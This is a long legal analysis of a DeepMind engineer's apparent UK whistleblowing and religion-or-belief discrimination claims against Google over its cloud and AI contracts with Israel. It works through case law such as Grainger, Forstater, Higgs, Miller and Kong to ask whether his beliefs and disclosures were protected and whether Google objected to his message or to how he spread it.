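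This is an expert's view of what companies ought to have done. It does not create a legal duty or establish that Alphabet broke one, but it could still have given an engineer at an Alphabet company a serious reason to think such a duty existed.

### What the High Court decided in Al-Haq

After reviewing arms exports, the British government suspended licences in September 2024 for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza, because it concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with the laws of war. It found a clear risk that Israel might use such equipment to commit or facilitate serious violations of those laws. The Foreign Secretary told the minister responsible for exports that this was "the only conclusion available to him".

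The government's export control unit wrote in June 2024 that it was "uncontentious" that conduct which could meet the physical part of the definition of genocide was continuing. But it thought a legitimate military campaign in a crowded urban area was a plausible alternative explanation, and concluded that Israel did not have genocidal intent. The government kept to that conclusion in July, when it changed its view of Israel's compliance with the laws of war.

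The suspension did not apply to most British parts for the F-35, a fighter jet that Israel flies. An international programme supplies the parts to many countries from a shared pool, and ministers said that Britain could not exclude Israel without disrupting the whole programme. Al-Haq challenged this exception under the Geneva Conventions, the Arms Trade Treaty, the Genocide Convention and customary law. Oxfam, Amnesty International UK and Human Rights Watch intervened in the case. Leigh Day, which now represents the engineer, acted for Oxfam. DPG, which acted for Amnesty and Human Rights Watch, summarises their argument in *UK Arms Exports to Israel* as being that a serious risk of genocide is enough to trigger the duty to prevent it, and that the duty then allows no exceptions.

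The High Court refused permission for the challenge on 30 June 2025. Males and Steyn held that the treaty questions were not justiciable, meaning not for a domestic court to decide. They said that ministers answerable to Parliament should decide whether Britain stayed in such an important defence programme. If the court could consider the treaties at all, it would ask only whether the government's view of them was tenable, and the judges thought it was. They also said that ruling against the government would "necessarily entail a condemnation of Israel's conduct".

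On 12 November 2025, the Court of Appeal refused Al-Haq permission to appeal. According to a press summary of *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025), two of the three main grounds failed because the minister had not purported to apply the government's licensing guidance when he made the F-35 exception. The court found no other compelling reason to hear the case. Such a refusal ordinarily ends a case in the English courts.

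Google could cite *Al-Haq* to show that English judges do not enforce the Genocide Convention directly, even against the state that signed it. The judgment does not help Google show that the engineer was wrong about Gaza, because the court did not find that Israel was innocent of genocide or that the exports complied with international law. The government's assessment of the laws of war gives him some support, because if ministers saw a clear risk of serious violations in 2024, his belief in 2025 that war crimes were taking place could hardly have been unreasonable.

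### Why the tribunal may not have to decide

Males and Steyn acknowledged that an English court can interpret a treaty when it needs to in order to answer a question of domestic law. The engineer's whistleblowing claim is a question of domestic law, but it does not require a ruling on the Genocide Convention, because the test in the *Employment Rights Act 1996, Section 43B* depends on what he reasonably believed. A ruling in his favour would therefore not condemn Israel or convict Google of anything.

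Section 43B(2), which lets events in Gaza count, refers to the law of the United Kingdom or of another country or territory. Google could argue that this excludes international law, which is not the law of any one country or territory. The engineer can reply that the subsection widens the definition and does not restrict it, and that section 43B(1) already covers any legal obligation. He could avoid the argument by relying on the offences in the 2001 and 1957 Acts, which are part of English law.

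Google's best answer is that it never had the duty the engineer describes. The Act covers a failure to comply with a legal obligation only if the person who fails is subject to that obligation. The duty to prevent genocide binds states, and Google is not a state. On this view, the engineer had a strong moral objection and described it in the language of a treaty that does not apply to his employer, and *Eiger* shows that a moral objection is not enough.

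This is probably right about the law on prevention, but it does not defeat the claim, because *Babula* protects a worker who reasonably believes that a legal duty exists, even if it does not. If the engineer was mistaken, his mistake would be fairly easy to understand. There is a legal duty to prevent genocide, and assisting one is a crime. A UN expert had named his employer's parent company and said that it should have withdrawn. Someone without legal training could conclude from this that the law required Google to stop.

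Google can respond that the belief must still be reasonable, and that anyone who reads Article I will see that the undertaking comes from the states that signed the treaty. A tribunal might expect a research engineer to check this before accusing his employer of breaking international law. Whether it found his belief reasonable would probably depend on how he expressed it at the time. A layman could more reasonably believe "Google is helping a state commit genocide, and that must be illegal" than a detailed but mistaken theory about a treaty, and the simpler belief also fits the criminal law better.

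If he relied instead on war crimes by Israeli commanders, Google's own duties would not matter, but he would have to show that his statements about Google's services gave people some information about those crimes. A flyer stating only that Google sold AI to the army would give more information about Google than about what the army did.

Whichever wrong he relies on, he has to show that his belief was reasonable when he made each disclosure. The ICJ's orders and the British government's decision on export licences were public by the end of 2024, and the special rapporteur's report by July 2025. The Commission of Inquiry did not publish its finding of genocide until 16 September 2025. The finding came too late to support anything he said at Google if he lost his job in early September, and could support only his last flyers and posters if he stayed until October.

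## Which beliefs the law protects

Whistleblowing law does not protect a purely moral objection, as *Eiger* shows, but the engineer's discrimination claim depends on one. He says Google discriminated against him because he believes that no one should be complicit in war crimes. He can win this claim without showing that Google helped anyone commit a war crime, but he must show that his belief is protected, meaning that it is a religious or philosophical belief that meets the legal test.

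Section 10 of the *Equality Act 2010* covers "any religious or philosophical belief", and the lack of one, but does not explain what makes a belief philosophical. Judges have developed a test by reading section 10 together with the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. McColgan and Taunton (2021) note that the Convention sets only a modest threshold.

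### The five criteria

The test comes from *Grainger plc v Nicholson*, a 2009 case in which the EAT held that a belief in climate change could qualify. Mr Justice Burton listed five criteria:

1. The person genuinely holds the belief.
2. It is a belief and not an opinion "based on the present state of information available".
3. It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
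4. It is sufficiently cogent, serious, cohesive and important.
5. It is worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity and consistent with other people's fundamental rights.

The Employment Appeal Tribunal applied the same list in *University of Bristol v Dr David Miller* (2026) and upheld a ruling that an anti-Zionist belief can qualify for protection.

Tribunals are not supposed to apply the criteria strictly. In *Williamson*, a 2005 case about corporal punishment in schools, Lord Nicholls called them "modest, objective minimum requirements" and warned against setting them so high that minority beliefs lost their protection. A court may ask whether a person sincerely holds a belief, but not whether the belief is correct. According to the Employment Appeal Tribunal, the belief need only affect one important aspect of the person's life, and it can be about a single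 issue.

### Beliefs on both sides of the line

Nicholson's case depended mostly on the second criterion, because a belief in climate change rests on scientific evidence and so looks like an opinion based on present information. Thompsons Solicitors' *Grainger plc and ors v Nicholson* quotes the first tribunal's answer that Nicholson had "settled views about climate change" and acted on them in how he lived. The judge contrasted this with an opinion on whether air travel is environmentally desirable. On appeal, Burton saw no reason to exclude a philosophical belief because it was based on science. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Grainger case* (2010) criticised the ruling for not entirely settling how beliefs relate to scientific evidence, and the engineer's case may face the same difficulty.

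Ethical veganism qualified as a protected belief in 2020, in the Employment Tribunals' *Mr J Casamitjana Costa v The League Against Cruel Sports*. The animal welfare charity that had employed Casamitjana conceded the point, but the judge still had to check that the concession was sound. He had 1,239 pages of evidence, much of it about daily life. Casamitjana avoided figs because a wasp larva might remain inside the fruit, and he normally walked to places within an hour's distance because a bus might hit insects or birds. The judge found that Casamitjana held a moral conviction with a long tradition, and that it did not require others to behave in a particular way.

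The background to *Casamitjana v The League Against Cruel Sports* resembles that of the engineer's case. The charity dismissed Casamitjana after he told colleagues that its pension funds were invested unethically, and said he had disobeyed an instruction not to give them financial advice (Webber, 2020). The 2020 ruling decided only that his belief could qualify for protection, not whether the charity had dismissed him because of it.

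The main authority on the fifth criterion is *Forstater v CGD Europe* (2021). In Casserley's (2021) summary, Maya Forstater believed that a person's sex is a biological fact that matters, cannot change, and is distinct from gender identity. An employment tribunal held that this belief was not worthy of respect in a democratic society. The EAT overturned the decision, holding that only beliefs comparable to Nazism, totalitarianism, or support for violence and hatred "in the gravest of forms" fail the fifth criterion. A belief that others find offensive or shocking can still pass.

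UK Human Rights Blog's *Law and the Culture War* (2021) lists further reasons for the decision. Many people, including respected academics, shared Forstater's belief, and it was consistent with existing law. She did not seek to destroy the rights of trans people. Brown (2021), in *When is a belief not worthy of respect in a democratic society*, adds that at this stage a tribunal should focus on the belief, not on how the person expressed it.

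A belief can still fail the criteria for protection. Steven Thomas, a consultant who had stood for election for the English Democrats, said a National Health Service (NHS) trust ended his work because of his English nationalism. The trust said he had failed to declare a criminal conviction, according to the Law Gazette. In *Mr S Thomas v Surrey and Borders Partnership NHS Foundation Trust*, an employment tribunal dismissed his discrimination complaint because his nationalism included anti-Islamic views that failed the fifth criterion.

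Thomas appealed and lost in 2024. Jenkins (2024), in *English Nationalism not a protected belief under the Equality Act*, explains that English nationalism itself could qualify, but Thomas also believed that Muslims should be forcibly removed from the country. Murray (2024), in *The Grainger Test Challenged*, describes the belief as nationalism with an "anti-Islamic, anti-immigrant tinge", which seems too mild. Thomas lost because of his particular version of nationalism, so nationalists with different beliefs might win.

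Colette Fairbanks, a former councillor for the anti-EU party UKIP, lost on different grounds. A drug and alcohol charity had dismissed her after she shared offensive posts about immigrants. Spencer West's *Tribunal Rules* (2024) reports that the tribunal treated her support for Brexit as a political opinion, not a philosophical belief. Burton thought that political beliefs such as socialism and free-market capitalism might qualify, but support for a single policy can fall short of a philosophy. Google could argue the same about the engineer's views.

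### The belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes

Google would struggle to show that the engineer does not genuinely hold this belief. He helped with a petition, argued with colleagues and, on his account, carried on after HR discouraged him. Google could ask why someone with this belief worked for a company that had openly signed Project Nimbus in 2021. He could answer that beliefs develop, as Lord Nicholls recognised, and that people do not always live up to them. Casamitjana had at first planned to wear out his leather shoes before replacing them, and the judge accepted that an ethical vegan might sometimes lapse.

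He should easily meet the second criterion if his belief is exactly as reported. "No one should be complicit in war crimes" is a statement about how people ought to behave. News from Gaza could change his mind about whether a particular army had committed a crime, but not about whether helping with one is wrong.

War crimes are a weighty matter. Lord Nicholls gave pacifism as an example of a non-religious belief that the Convention protects. The engineer's principle is less demanding than pacifism, since a person can accept that some wars are justified and still refuse to help with crimes committed in them.

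Cogency is a little harder to show because "complicit" is vague. It might describe an engineer who trains a model that an army uses, a payroll clerk at the same company, or anyone whose pension fund owns its shares. The engineer should be ready to say which kinds of involvement he counts as complicity, though he does not need a complete theory. The Vegan Society, whose definition the tribunal used in Casamitjana's case, asks people to avoid exploiting animals "as far as possible and practical", which also leaves plenty of room for argument.

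The engineer's belief is very different from Thomas's on the fifth criterion. Google might argue that the flyers distressed some colleagues, but that is an objection to how he expressed his belief rather than to the belief itself.

The principle therefore very probably qualifies, and Google may not bother to contest it.

### Is the belief too ordinary?

The law does not require a belief to be unusual, so the engineer's belief that people should not be complicit in war crimes is not excluded just because nearly everyone shares it. Section 10 covers the most widely held religions, and in *Forstater* it helped the claimant that others shared her view.

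The objection is stronger on causation. Section 13 forbids an employer to treat someone less favourably *because of* the belief. If the managers who dealt with the engineer also thought that nobody should assist war crimes, Google can argue that the belief was unlikely to be their reason for getting rid of him.

He could answer that he believes something more demanding than his managers do. Most people oppose cruelty to animals, but few investigate how their banknotes are made, as Casamitjana did. Many people who condemn war crimes would likewise not blame a software engineer for what a distant customer does with a cloud service. If the engineer believes that even such remote help is wrong, and that anyone who discovers it must object, his belief is more distinctive. He would need evidence that he held this specific belief while he worked at Google.

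The belief is still a moral conviction even though assisting a war crime is already an offence in England. Consistency with the law counted in favour of Forstater's belief.

Google could still press him to say which meaning of "complicit" he intends. Legal complicity depends on what the helper knew or intended, but in the everyday moral sense, people can be complicit by profiting from a wrong or choosing not to look into it. The everyday sense suits a philosophical belief better and more clearly covers his objection to Google's sales. Using it doesn't undermine his whistleblowing claim, because he can believe both that Google was acting immorally and that it was breaking the law, but he has to prove separately that he held the second belief.

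### The principle, the genocide and Google's part in it

The hardest objection is that Google and the engineer may not disagree about the principle at all. They may disagree only about the facts. His reported case involves three propositions:

1. No one should be complicit in war crimes.
2. Israel is committing genocide in Gaza.
3. Google is helping it to do so.

Foxglove's account of the claim presents only the moral principle as the protected belief. The flyer about "military AI" asserted the other two.

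*London Ambulance Service NHS Trust v Mr Ricky Garrett* (2026), an appeal to the Employment Appeal Tribunal, concerned an ambulance crew member who believed that all people should be treated equally regardless of colour or culture. In June 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, Garrett expressed views rejecting the concept of systemic racism. The employment tribunal found, by a majority, that in doing so he had manifested his belief in equal treatment. Manifesting a belief means expressing it through words or conduct closely connected to it.

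The EAT disagreed. It reasoned that someone who believes in equal treatment could equally well think that systemic racism exists, so simply denying that it exists does not express a belief in equal treatment (Harris, 2026, *No protection for belief that all people should be treated equally*). The reasoning Harris describes concerns whether the remark expressed the belief, although the article's title suggests that the belief itself lost protection.

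The engineer's case has the same gap. A Google manager could sincerely hold the engineer's principle and still think that Israel is fighting lawfully, or that Google's services have nothing to do with how it fights. Under the reasoning in *Garrett*, merely stating that Israel is committing genocide, or that Google is helping, would not manifest the principle.

His best reply may be the other line on the flyers, "Is your paycheck worth this?" It adds little to his whistleblowing claim, but it is probably the more useful line for his belief claim, because it prompts colleagues to consider their own part in a wrong. Together, the two lines apply a moral principle to alleged facts. Garrett's denial of systemic racism, at least as Harris reports it, did not connect a moral principle to facts in this way.

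Alternatively, the engineer could argue that the judgement about genocide is a protected belief. Nicholson's belief about the climate also contained a factual claim, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal confirmed in 2026 that research can inform a belief without reducing it to an opinion. But he would have to show that his view of Gaza was a settled conviction. If he would abandon that view once the International Court of Justice ruled that Israel lacked genocidal intent, it looks more like a conclusion from the evidence so far.

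The engineer's judgement about Google is the least likely to qualify for protection, because it concerns one company's contracts and a single disclosed document might change it. If the records showed that the Israeli army used Google only for payroll, he might still object, but he would presumably have to change his account of what Google was doing.

The closest reported case is a mixed precedent for the engineer. In May 2021 two Muslim employees of Lloyds Bank, Ms Sohail and Mrs Khalid, posted internal messages calling on the bank to divest from companies they said were profiting from violations of international law in Palestine. Lloyds gave both final written warnings. They claimed discrimination, relying on anti-Zionist belief and their faith, and lost in February 2026, according to the European Legal Support Center's *Employment Tribunal Rules Against Claim of Discrimination against Two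 Muslim Employees* (2026). The center instructed their barrister, so its account comes from the losing side.

The tribunal held that in 2021 the women's views on Zionism were still political opinions. Sohail's had developed into a philosophical belief by the final hearing, more than two years later, but that was too late to help her claim. The tribunal added that it would have found discrimination if the women had held protected beliefs when they posted. This part of the decision should be a problem for the engineer only if he relies on a belief about Israel, because a general principle about war crimes is much easier to recognise as a belief from the start.

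The other part of the *Lloyds* ruling is a greater threat to his claim. The law protected the women's opposition to oppression and racism, which the tribunal accepted was a genuine part of their faith. But the tribunal found that their posts about companies and Palestine were not connected closely enough to that belief to manifest it. *Garrett* supports the same approach and, unlike *Lloyds*, is binding.

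The wording of the engineer's belief in the claim form could therefore considerably affect the outcome. A narrow moral principle easily qualifies for protection but may not cover what he said at work. A belief that includes Israel and Google would cover the flyers much better, but Google would have stronger grounds for arguing that it is an opinion rather than a protected belief.

### Belief and race

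The law treats the engineer's Palestinian heritage separately from belief. It falls under race, which section 9 of the Equality Act defines to include colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins. A claimant who relies on race does not have to satisfy the *Grainger* criteria, which require a belief to be, among other things, cogent and worthy of respect.

Race is not among the three claims that Foxglove lists. For a direct race discrimination claim, the engineer would have to show that Google treated him worse than it would have treated a colleague of another origin who had handed out the same flyers. His belief claim instead compares his treatment with that of someone who did not share or express his belief. If a Palestinian employee who said nothing about Gaza would have had no trouble at Google, and a colleague with no connection to the region would have lost his job over the same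 flyers, that would suggest Google objected to the message rather than to anyone's origin.

The same events can give rise to claims of both belief and race discrimination. According to Old Square Chambers' *London Ambulance Service NHS Trust v Mr Rickey Garrett*, Garrett, who identified as white British, originally won three complaints of belief discrimination and one of race discrimination, but the EAT allowed the trust's appeal. A race claim in the DeepMind case would need evidence of how Google treated other employees who protested in the same way, and nothing published about the case describes this.

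His heritage could still come up in the belief claim. It may help explain why he felt so strongly, but Google might use it to argue that he cared about one people's suffering rather than war crimes in general. His campaign to restore the AI Principles would be a good answer to that argument, because the deleted pledge on weapons applied to every army, including those of Britain and the United States.

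## Punishing the message or the way it was spread

Google could accept that the engineer held a protected belief and made a protected disclosure, but deny that either affected how his job ended. It could say that it objected to him leafleting the office after HR had spoken to him, regardless of the leaflets' content. Google has not argued this publicly, but its assurance about opinions shared in line with its policies is consistent with the argument.

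An employer's argument that it punished the way an employee spread a message, rather than the message itself, is sometimes true. But an employer that dislikes a message can nearly always find fault with how the employee delivered it. Tribunals test this argument differently in belief and whistleblowing cases, so the engineer could win one claim and lose the other on the same facts.

### Page, Higgs and the expression of a belief

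Richard Page, a Christian, was a magistrate and a board member of an NHS trust. In 2014 he objected to a same-sex couple's application to adopt a child, and in 2016 he lost both posts, according to the BBC's *Gay adoption row magistrate Richard Page loses appeal*. He had also given media interviews about his views. He sued the Lord Chancellor and the Lord Chief Justice in one case and the NHS Trust Development Authority in another, and lost both cases in the Court of Appeal in 2021, as Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Appeal rejects appeal by ex-magistrate over dismissal* reports. In the NHS case, Lord Justice Underhill explained how a tribunal should analyse this kind of claim.

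A tribunal has to decide whether the employee's words or conduct manifested the belief, and it is not enough that the belief led to them. Page's opinions on adoption plainly came from his faith, but the tribunal found that his public statements did not manifest it. According to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Law Cases*, the Court of Appeal held that the tribunal was entitled to judge how close and direct the connection was between his statements and his faith. *Garrett* and the *Lloyds* ruling suggest that the engineer faces the same difficulty.

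If the employee did manifest the belief, the tribunal examines why the employer acted. An employer discriminates if it acts because the employee holds or expresses a protected belief, but not if it acts because the employee expressed the belief in a way "to which objection could justifiably be taken". If the circumstances do not justify the employer's action, the tribunal treats its complaint about how the belief was expressed as an objection to the belief itself.

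In *Kristie Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), the Court of Appeal confirmed that the employer's response must also be proportionate, meaning it goes no further than a legitimate aim justifies. Higgs was a pastoral administrator and work experience manager at a school, according to Cloisters' *Manifestation of belief*. She used her personal Facebook account to post messages, mostly copied from other people, that opposed teaching children about "gender fluidity" and teaching them that same-sex marriage is equivalent to marriage between a man and a woman. A parent complained, and the school dismissed Higgs.

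The school argued that the posts insulted "the LGBT crowd" and could damage the school's reputation. The court agreed that the language was provocative and that Higgs had been unwise, but held that dismissing her was disproportionate. She had worked there for six years without complaint. Nothing suggested that she had expressed these views at work or would treat gay or trans pupils differently. The posts did not express hatred or disgust, and few people could see them.

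As far as anyone has reported, the engineer's flyers stayed inside DeepMind's offices, which helps him because Google would struggle to show that they harmed its public reputation. But unlike Higgs, he campaigned at work, among people who had not chosen to read his views.

*Higgs* left an oddity in the law that Webber and Leonhardt (2025) call a "vexed question" in *Justifying the unjustifiable*. An employer normally cannot justify direct discrimination, but the Court of Appeal made justification part of the analysis of why the employer acted. It did so to make the Equality Act compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which permits some limits on how people express their beliefs.

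To justify a sanction, an employer must have a basis for it in the employment contract or its policies, precise enough for employees to foresee roughly what will happen if they break the rule. The sanction must also be rationally connected to a legitimate aim. The tribunal asks whether a milder response would have achieved that aim, and whether the harm to the employee outweighs the benefit.

In *Higgs* the courts approved a list of matters for tribunals to consider. They include what the employee said, in what tone, how often and to whom, and how far it intruded on other people's rights or on the running of the business. Tribunals also consider whether readers might mistake the views for the employer's, whether the employee had power over the people affected, and whether vulnerable clients might suffer.

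### The Miller case

The appeal ruling closest in subject to the engineer's case is *University of Bristol v Miller*, which the Employment Appeal Tribunal decided on 4 August 2026. David Miller was a professor of political sociology who studied the Zionist movement, among other subjects. He believed that political Zionism was inherently racist, imperialist and colonial, and should be opposed. He defined political Zionism as the ideology that a state for Jewish people should exist in the territory of the former British Mandate of Palestine.

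Bristol dismissed him over three statements he made in February 2021:

- On 13 February he told a public meeting, which people could also watch online, that the aim was "to end Zionism as a functioning ideology of the world". He said the head of the university's Jewish Society and the president of the Union of Jewish Students had attacked and complained about him, and he described both organisations as part of the Zionist movement.
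- On 17 February he told the Jewish Chronicle that Jewish students were "being used as political pawns by a violent, racist foreign regime".
- On 18 February he wrote to a student journalist that Zionism "has no place in any society". He accused the Jewish Society and the Union of Jewish Students of "manufactured hysteria" and of trying to get him sacked.

The Jewish Society was among those who criticised the speech online. Other critics accused Miller of antisemitism, and one wrongly accused him of advocating genocide. Many people wrote to the university demanding that it discipline him. The university asked Aileen McColgan, a barrister, whether he had gone beyond acceptable speech, and she found no formal case to answer. The university nevertheless began disciplinary proceedings. On 1 October 2021 Professor Norman, a dean, dismissed Miller without notice for gross misconduct. At the tribunal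 the university accepted that it had not dismissed him for antisemitism.

Norman wrote in her 53-page letter that Miller was entitled to his beliefs but had singled out students, over whom a professor has considerable power. She was objecting to how he expressed his beliefs, but her own evidence weakened that argument. She objected to a passage calling Israel a settler-colonial society because it "did not respect the beliefs of Zionists". She also effectively conceded that linking the student groups to Israel in a pro-Zionist context would not have been gross misconduct. A few months earlier, the university had taken no action when Miller made similar comments about students without expressing these views on Zionism.

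The employment tribunal concluded that the university had dismissed Miller for a combination of his views on Zionism and his remarks about students. The EAT considered the two separately. The tribunal had found nothing objectionable in how he expressed his views on Zionism. Because those views were a material part of the reason for his dismissal, it was direct discrimination and the university could not justify it.

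The remarks about students did not manifest his protected belief, because he had not mentioned students in the belief he put before the tribunal. The university could therefore find him guilty of misconduct for those remarks without discriminating against him. The EAT also rejected his complaint that the investigator had harassed him by recommending disciplinary proceedings.

The EAT also approved the tribunal's reasoning on proportionality, in case this analysis was wrong. The university had legitimate aims in protecting its reputation and other people's rights. The tribunal had heard evidence of possible risks to students' health and safety, but none of actual harm. Some penalty short of dismissal would have been proportionate, and Bristol could have given Miller a warning and told him more clearly what it expected when staff commented publicly on students.

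Summaries of the case tend to stress this last point. *Dealing with protected beliefs*, a note by the law firm Burness Paull, concludes from the case that an employer may discipline someone for expressing a belief in an objectionable way if the response is proportionate. That is accurate after *Higgs*, but on the EAT's main reasoning Bristol lost before the question of proportionality arose. It would still have lost with a milder sanction if it had imposed that sanction partly for an unobjectionable expression of his belief.

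The EAT upheld a 50% reduction in Miller's awards for unfair dismissal because his remarks about students were blameworthy and contributed to the dismissal. Times Higher Education's *Bristol loses appeal over ‘anti-Zionist’ academic’s dismissal* reports that his compensation should be halved, but the reduction does not yet apply to compensation for discrimination, which the tribunal still has to decide.

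In August 2023, long after his dismissal, Miller posted that Jews were not discriminated against and were overrepresented in positions of power. The tribunal found a 30% chance that Bristol would have fairly dismissed him over such posts by that October. The EAT could not see what evidence supported that figure, or whether the posts would have justified dismissal at all, so it sent this one point back to the same tribunal.

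The University of Bristol said it was disappointed by the judgment. It had argued that *Higgs* was wrongly decided. It knew the EAT was bound to follow *Higgs*, but wanted to keep the argument available for a further appeal. If a higher court considers that argument, the test could change before a tribunal hears the engineer's case.

### Separating a disclosure from the way the worker made it

In a whistleblowing claim, the tribunal has to find the employer's real reason for acting, which may be something the worker did in connection with the disclosure rather than the disclosure itself. Whistleblowing law has no equivalent of the proportionality test in *Higgs*.

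An early example is *Bolton School v Evans*, in which an employee broke into his school's computer system and received a formal warning. He resigned and claimed that the school had punished him for a protected disclosure. The Court of Appeal gave "disclosure" its ordinary meaning and held that the warning was for "irresponsible conduct", not for telling the school about the flaw (*Bolton School v Evans CA 15 Nov 2006*). *When is disclosure not disclosure* (Barnett, 2006) says he had obtained permission beforehand, which makes the result look rather harsh.

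*Bolton School* would help Google more if the engineer had broken into a restricted system to find out about Nimbus, but no report suggests that he did. Handing someone a flyer is a way of telling them something, so it is harder to separate from the disclosure than Evans's intrusion, which was a way of proving his point.

The fullest explanation of the principle comes from *Martin v Devonshires Solicitors*, a 2010 discrimination appeal whose reasoning also applies to whistleblowing. A legal secretary complained of discrimination, accusing two partners of insulting her. The incidents had never happened, and a psychiatrist thought she had probably hallucinated the remarks. She could not accept this, and the firm dismissed her because it feared more false accusations. The EAT's judgment, reproduced in Employment Cases Update's *Martin v Devonshires Solicitors UKEAT/0086/10/DA*, held that the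 firm had acted because of her illness and its likely effects, not because she had complained.

Underhill, then president of the EAT, gave simpler examples of conduct an employer can object to even when the complaint is genuine, such as making it in violently racist language, accompanying it with threats, or telephoning the managing director at home at three in the morning to make it. But he warned that employers could abuse the distinction. An employer that objects only to "ordinary" unreasonable behaviour, such as intemperate language or inaccurate statements, should normally be treated as objecting to the complaint itself. On that approach, Google could not easily rely on the bluntness of the flyers, or on a mistake in them about what it sold.

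Later appeals have tried to limit *Martin*. Employment Cases Update's *Woodhouse v West North West Homes Leeds Ltd UKEAT/0007/12/SM* describes *Martin* as exceptional and not a template. The Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT) there overturned a tribunal that had thought an employee with many grievances was in the same position as the secretary in *Martin*. In *Mr H Fullah v Medical Research Council* (2022), the EAT held that the tribunal was wrong not to ask what had caused a working relationship to break down, and whether that cause could be separated from the employee's complaints. Google therefore could not defeat the claim just by saying that trust had gone.

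### Kong and the worry about whistleblowers

The Court of Appeal's decision in *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022) shows how far an employer can take the argument. Ling Kong, the bank's head of financial audit, was worried that the bank was using a contract template designed for lending between banks in its dealings with companies that were not banks. She raised this with Jenny Harding, the head of legal, who walked out and slammed the door. In an email the next day, Kong explained that raising the point in her audit report might have made readers question Harding's "professional awareness (not integrity)".

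Harding refused mediation and said she could no longer work with Kong. Three senior people, including the head of HR, then decided to dismiss Kong. The employment tribunal accepted that Kong had made protected disclosures and that these had influenced Harding's hostile treatment of her. But it found that the three had dismissed her mainly because she had questioned a colleague's competence, so her claim of automatically unfair dismissal failed. Her claim about Harding's treatment also failed, because she had brought it too late.

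Protect, a whistleblowing charity, intervened in Kong's appeal. It argued that disclosures often criticise colleagues, who often take offence, and that whistleblower protection would be worth little if an employer could dismiss a worker for the criticism and the offence. Protect wanted tribunals to separate conduct from a disclosure only if the conduct was wholly unreasonable or amounted to serious misconduct.

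The Court of Appeal refused to set any such threshold. Lady Justice Simler said the only question was what had motivated the decision-makers. Kong's disclosure implied a criticism of Harding, but she did not need to spell it out. The managers genuinely thought her email was unacceptable, and their view mattered even though the tribunal thought she had behaved reasonably for the most part.

Simler added some safeguards. She said that offence and implied criticism are normally inseparable from whistleblowing. The way a worker makes the disclosure is normally inseparable too, unless it has some special feature such as racist abuse. If the worker did nothing wrong, the tribunal should examine the employer's explanation particularly closely. Underhill, another judge on the court, denied that the decision opened "any general breach in whistle-blower protection".

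Protect's worry is still reasonable. Kong was an auditor, so finding fault was her job. She had raised the matter privately to spare Harding embarrassment, and the tribunal found her email conciliatory. If managers can separate that email from the disclosure it contained, they can probably do the same with much ordinary workplace criticism, as long as the tribunal believes them. Kong, who had worked at the bank for more than eight years, at least won her ordinary unfair dismissal claim. The engineer may not have served long enough to bring one.

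An employer can sometimes lawfully move even whistleblowers who behaved well. In *Fecitt v NHS Manchester*, which Simler discussed, nurses correctly reported that a colleague had exaggerated his qualifications. The dispute split the workplace, and managers redeployed two of the nurses and removed another. The Court of Appeal accepted that the managers had acted to end the conflict, but said that such treatment "cries out for an explanation". If Google said that the flyers had set colleagues against each other, it would need evidence of a conflict that it had to resolve.

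### How much of the reason has to be unlawful

The engineer's claims also differ in how far the protected belief or disclosure must have contributed to Google's decision.

| Claim | Required contribution | How the tribunal treats an objection to the employee's manner |
|---|---|---|
| Belief discrimination, including dismissal | A material influence, even if other reasons mattered more | Decides for itself whether the manner was objectionable and the response proportionate |
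| Whistleblowing detriment | A material influence, meaning more than a trivial one | Decides what the person responsible really objected to |
| Automatically unfair dismissal for whistleblowing | The only or principal reason | Decides what the people who dismissed the worker really objected to |

Suppose a Google manager dismissed the engineer mainly for ignoring an instruction, but also because the manager disliked the flyers' message about Gaza. The discrimination claim could succeed, as Miller's did, if the flyers manifested a protected belief and the engineer expressed it in an unobjectionable way. The claim of automatically unfair dismissal would fail even if the flyers also contained a protected disclosure, because the disclosure was not the principal reason for the dismissal.

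Foxglove describes the engineer's whistleblowing claim as one of detriment, which has an easier test than unfair dismissal. But as Simler explained, the detriment provision does not apply when the detriment is the employee's dismissal, which falls under the unfair dismissal rules instead. The detriment claim could still cover what happened before he left, such as a threat or a reprimand at one of the HR meetings.

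In belief cases the tribunal also decides for itself what conduct is acceptable, whereas in *Kong* the managers' honest opinion was enough. So if Google's managers sincerely but unreasonably thought that leafleting was gross misconduct, the whistleblowing claim could fail for that reason, but the belief claim should not.

### Four versions of the leafleting

The four versions of the facts below assume, in the engineer's favour, that his words manifested his protected belief and contained a protected disclosure. The only remaining question is whether Google could rely on how he spread his message.

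If he had left only one flyer in an office kitchen and Google had dismissed him for it, Google would have had little to object to except the words. One flyer would hardly have disrupted the business, and Google could have removed it and asked him not to leave another, so dismissal would almost certainly have been disproportionate. Google would also have struggled to defend the whistleblowing claim, because leaving the flyer was merely how he passed on the information.

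Another possibility is that he kept leafleting after HR told him to stop. This is closest to what he describes, although no published account includes a clear instruction from HR. If HR had told him that nobody could distribute leaflets on any subject, and had offered him another way to raise his concerns, Google would have a good argument on both claims. His disobedience would be a separate reason for acting, and Google would already have tried something milder than dismissal. It might still have to explain why it did not give him a formal warning first.

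The position changes if HR told him only to stop mentioning Gaza. That instruction restricts the message, so Google would have to justify it before relying on his refusal to obey. Otherwise an employer could ban staff from expressing a protected belief in the office, then treat any breach as insubordination and dismiss them for it. In the whistleblowing claim, an order not to repeat a disclosure is hard to separate from the disclosure itself. Even so, after *Kong*, a tribunal might accept that a manager honestly cared about the defiance and not the subject.

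An email accusing a named colleague would weaken both claims. If the engineer had written to a whole department that a particular sales manager was "complicit in genocide", Google could compare this with Miller's remarks about students. Believing that nobody should be complicit in war crimes does not entail believing that this manager is. Google could also cite *Kong* and argue that he did not need to attack an individual to report what the company was selling.

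The engineer would have a better answer if the manager had approved the sale and the engineer had named them only to identify who was responsible, because the criticism would then be part of the information. An email to the manager's superior would also be easier to defend than one to the whole department. Under the belief claim, Google's response would still have to be proportionate, which for a single email might mean a warning or a request to apologise.

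If he posted a polite, factual message on an internal forum and Google deleted it but took no other action, he could argue that the deletion was a detriment. In *Fullah* the EAT held that a suspension was a detriment because the employee reasonably saw it as one, though a suspension is much more serious than losing a forum post. He would then need to show only that the disclosure had materially influenced Google's decision to delete the message.

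Since nothing was wrong with the post's tone, Google would need another reason for deleting it, such as a rule limiting that forum to technical questions. Deleting a post is a far milder restriction than dismissal, so such a rule might well be proportionate if Google enforced it consistently. If Google removed only criticism of its military contracts, it would appear to be objecting to the message.

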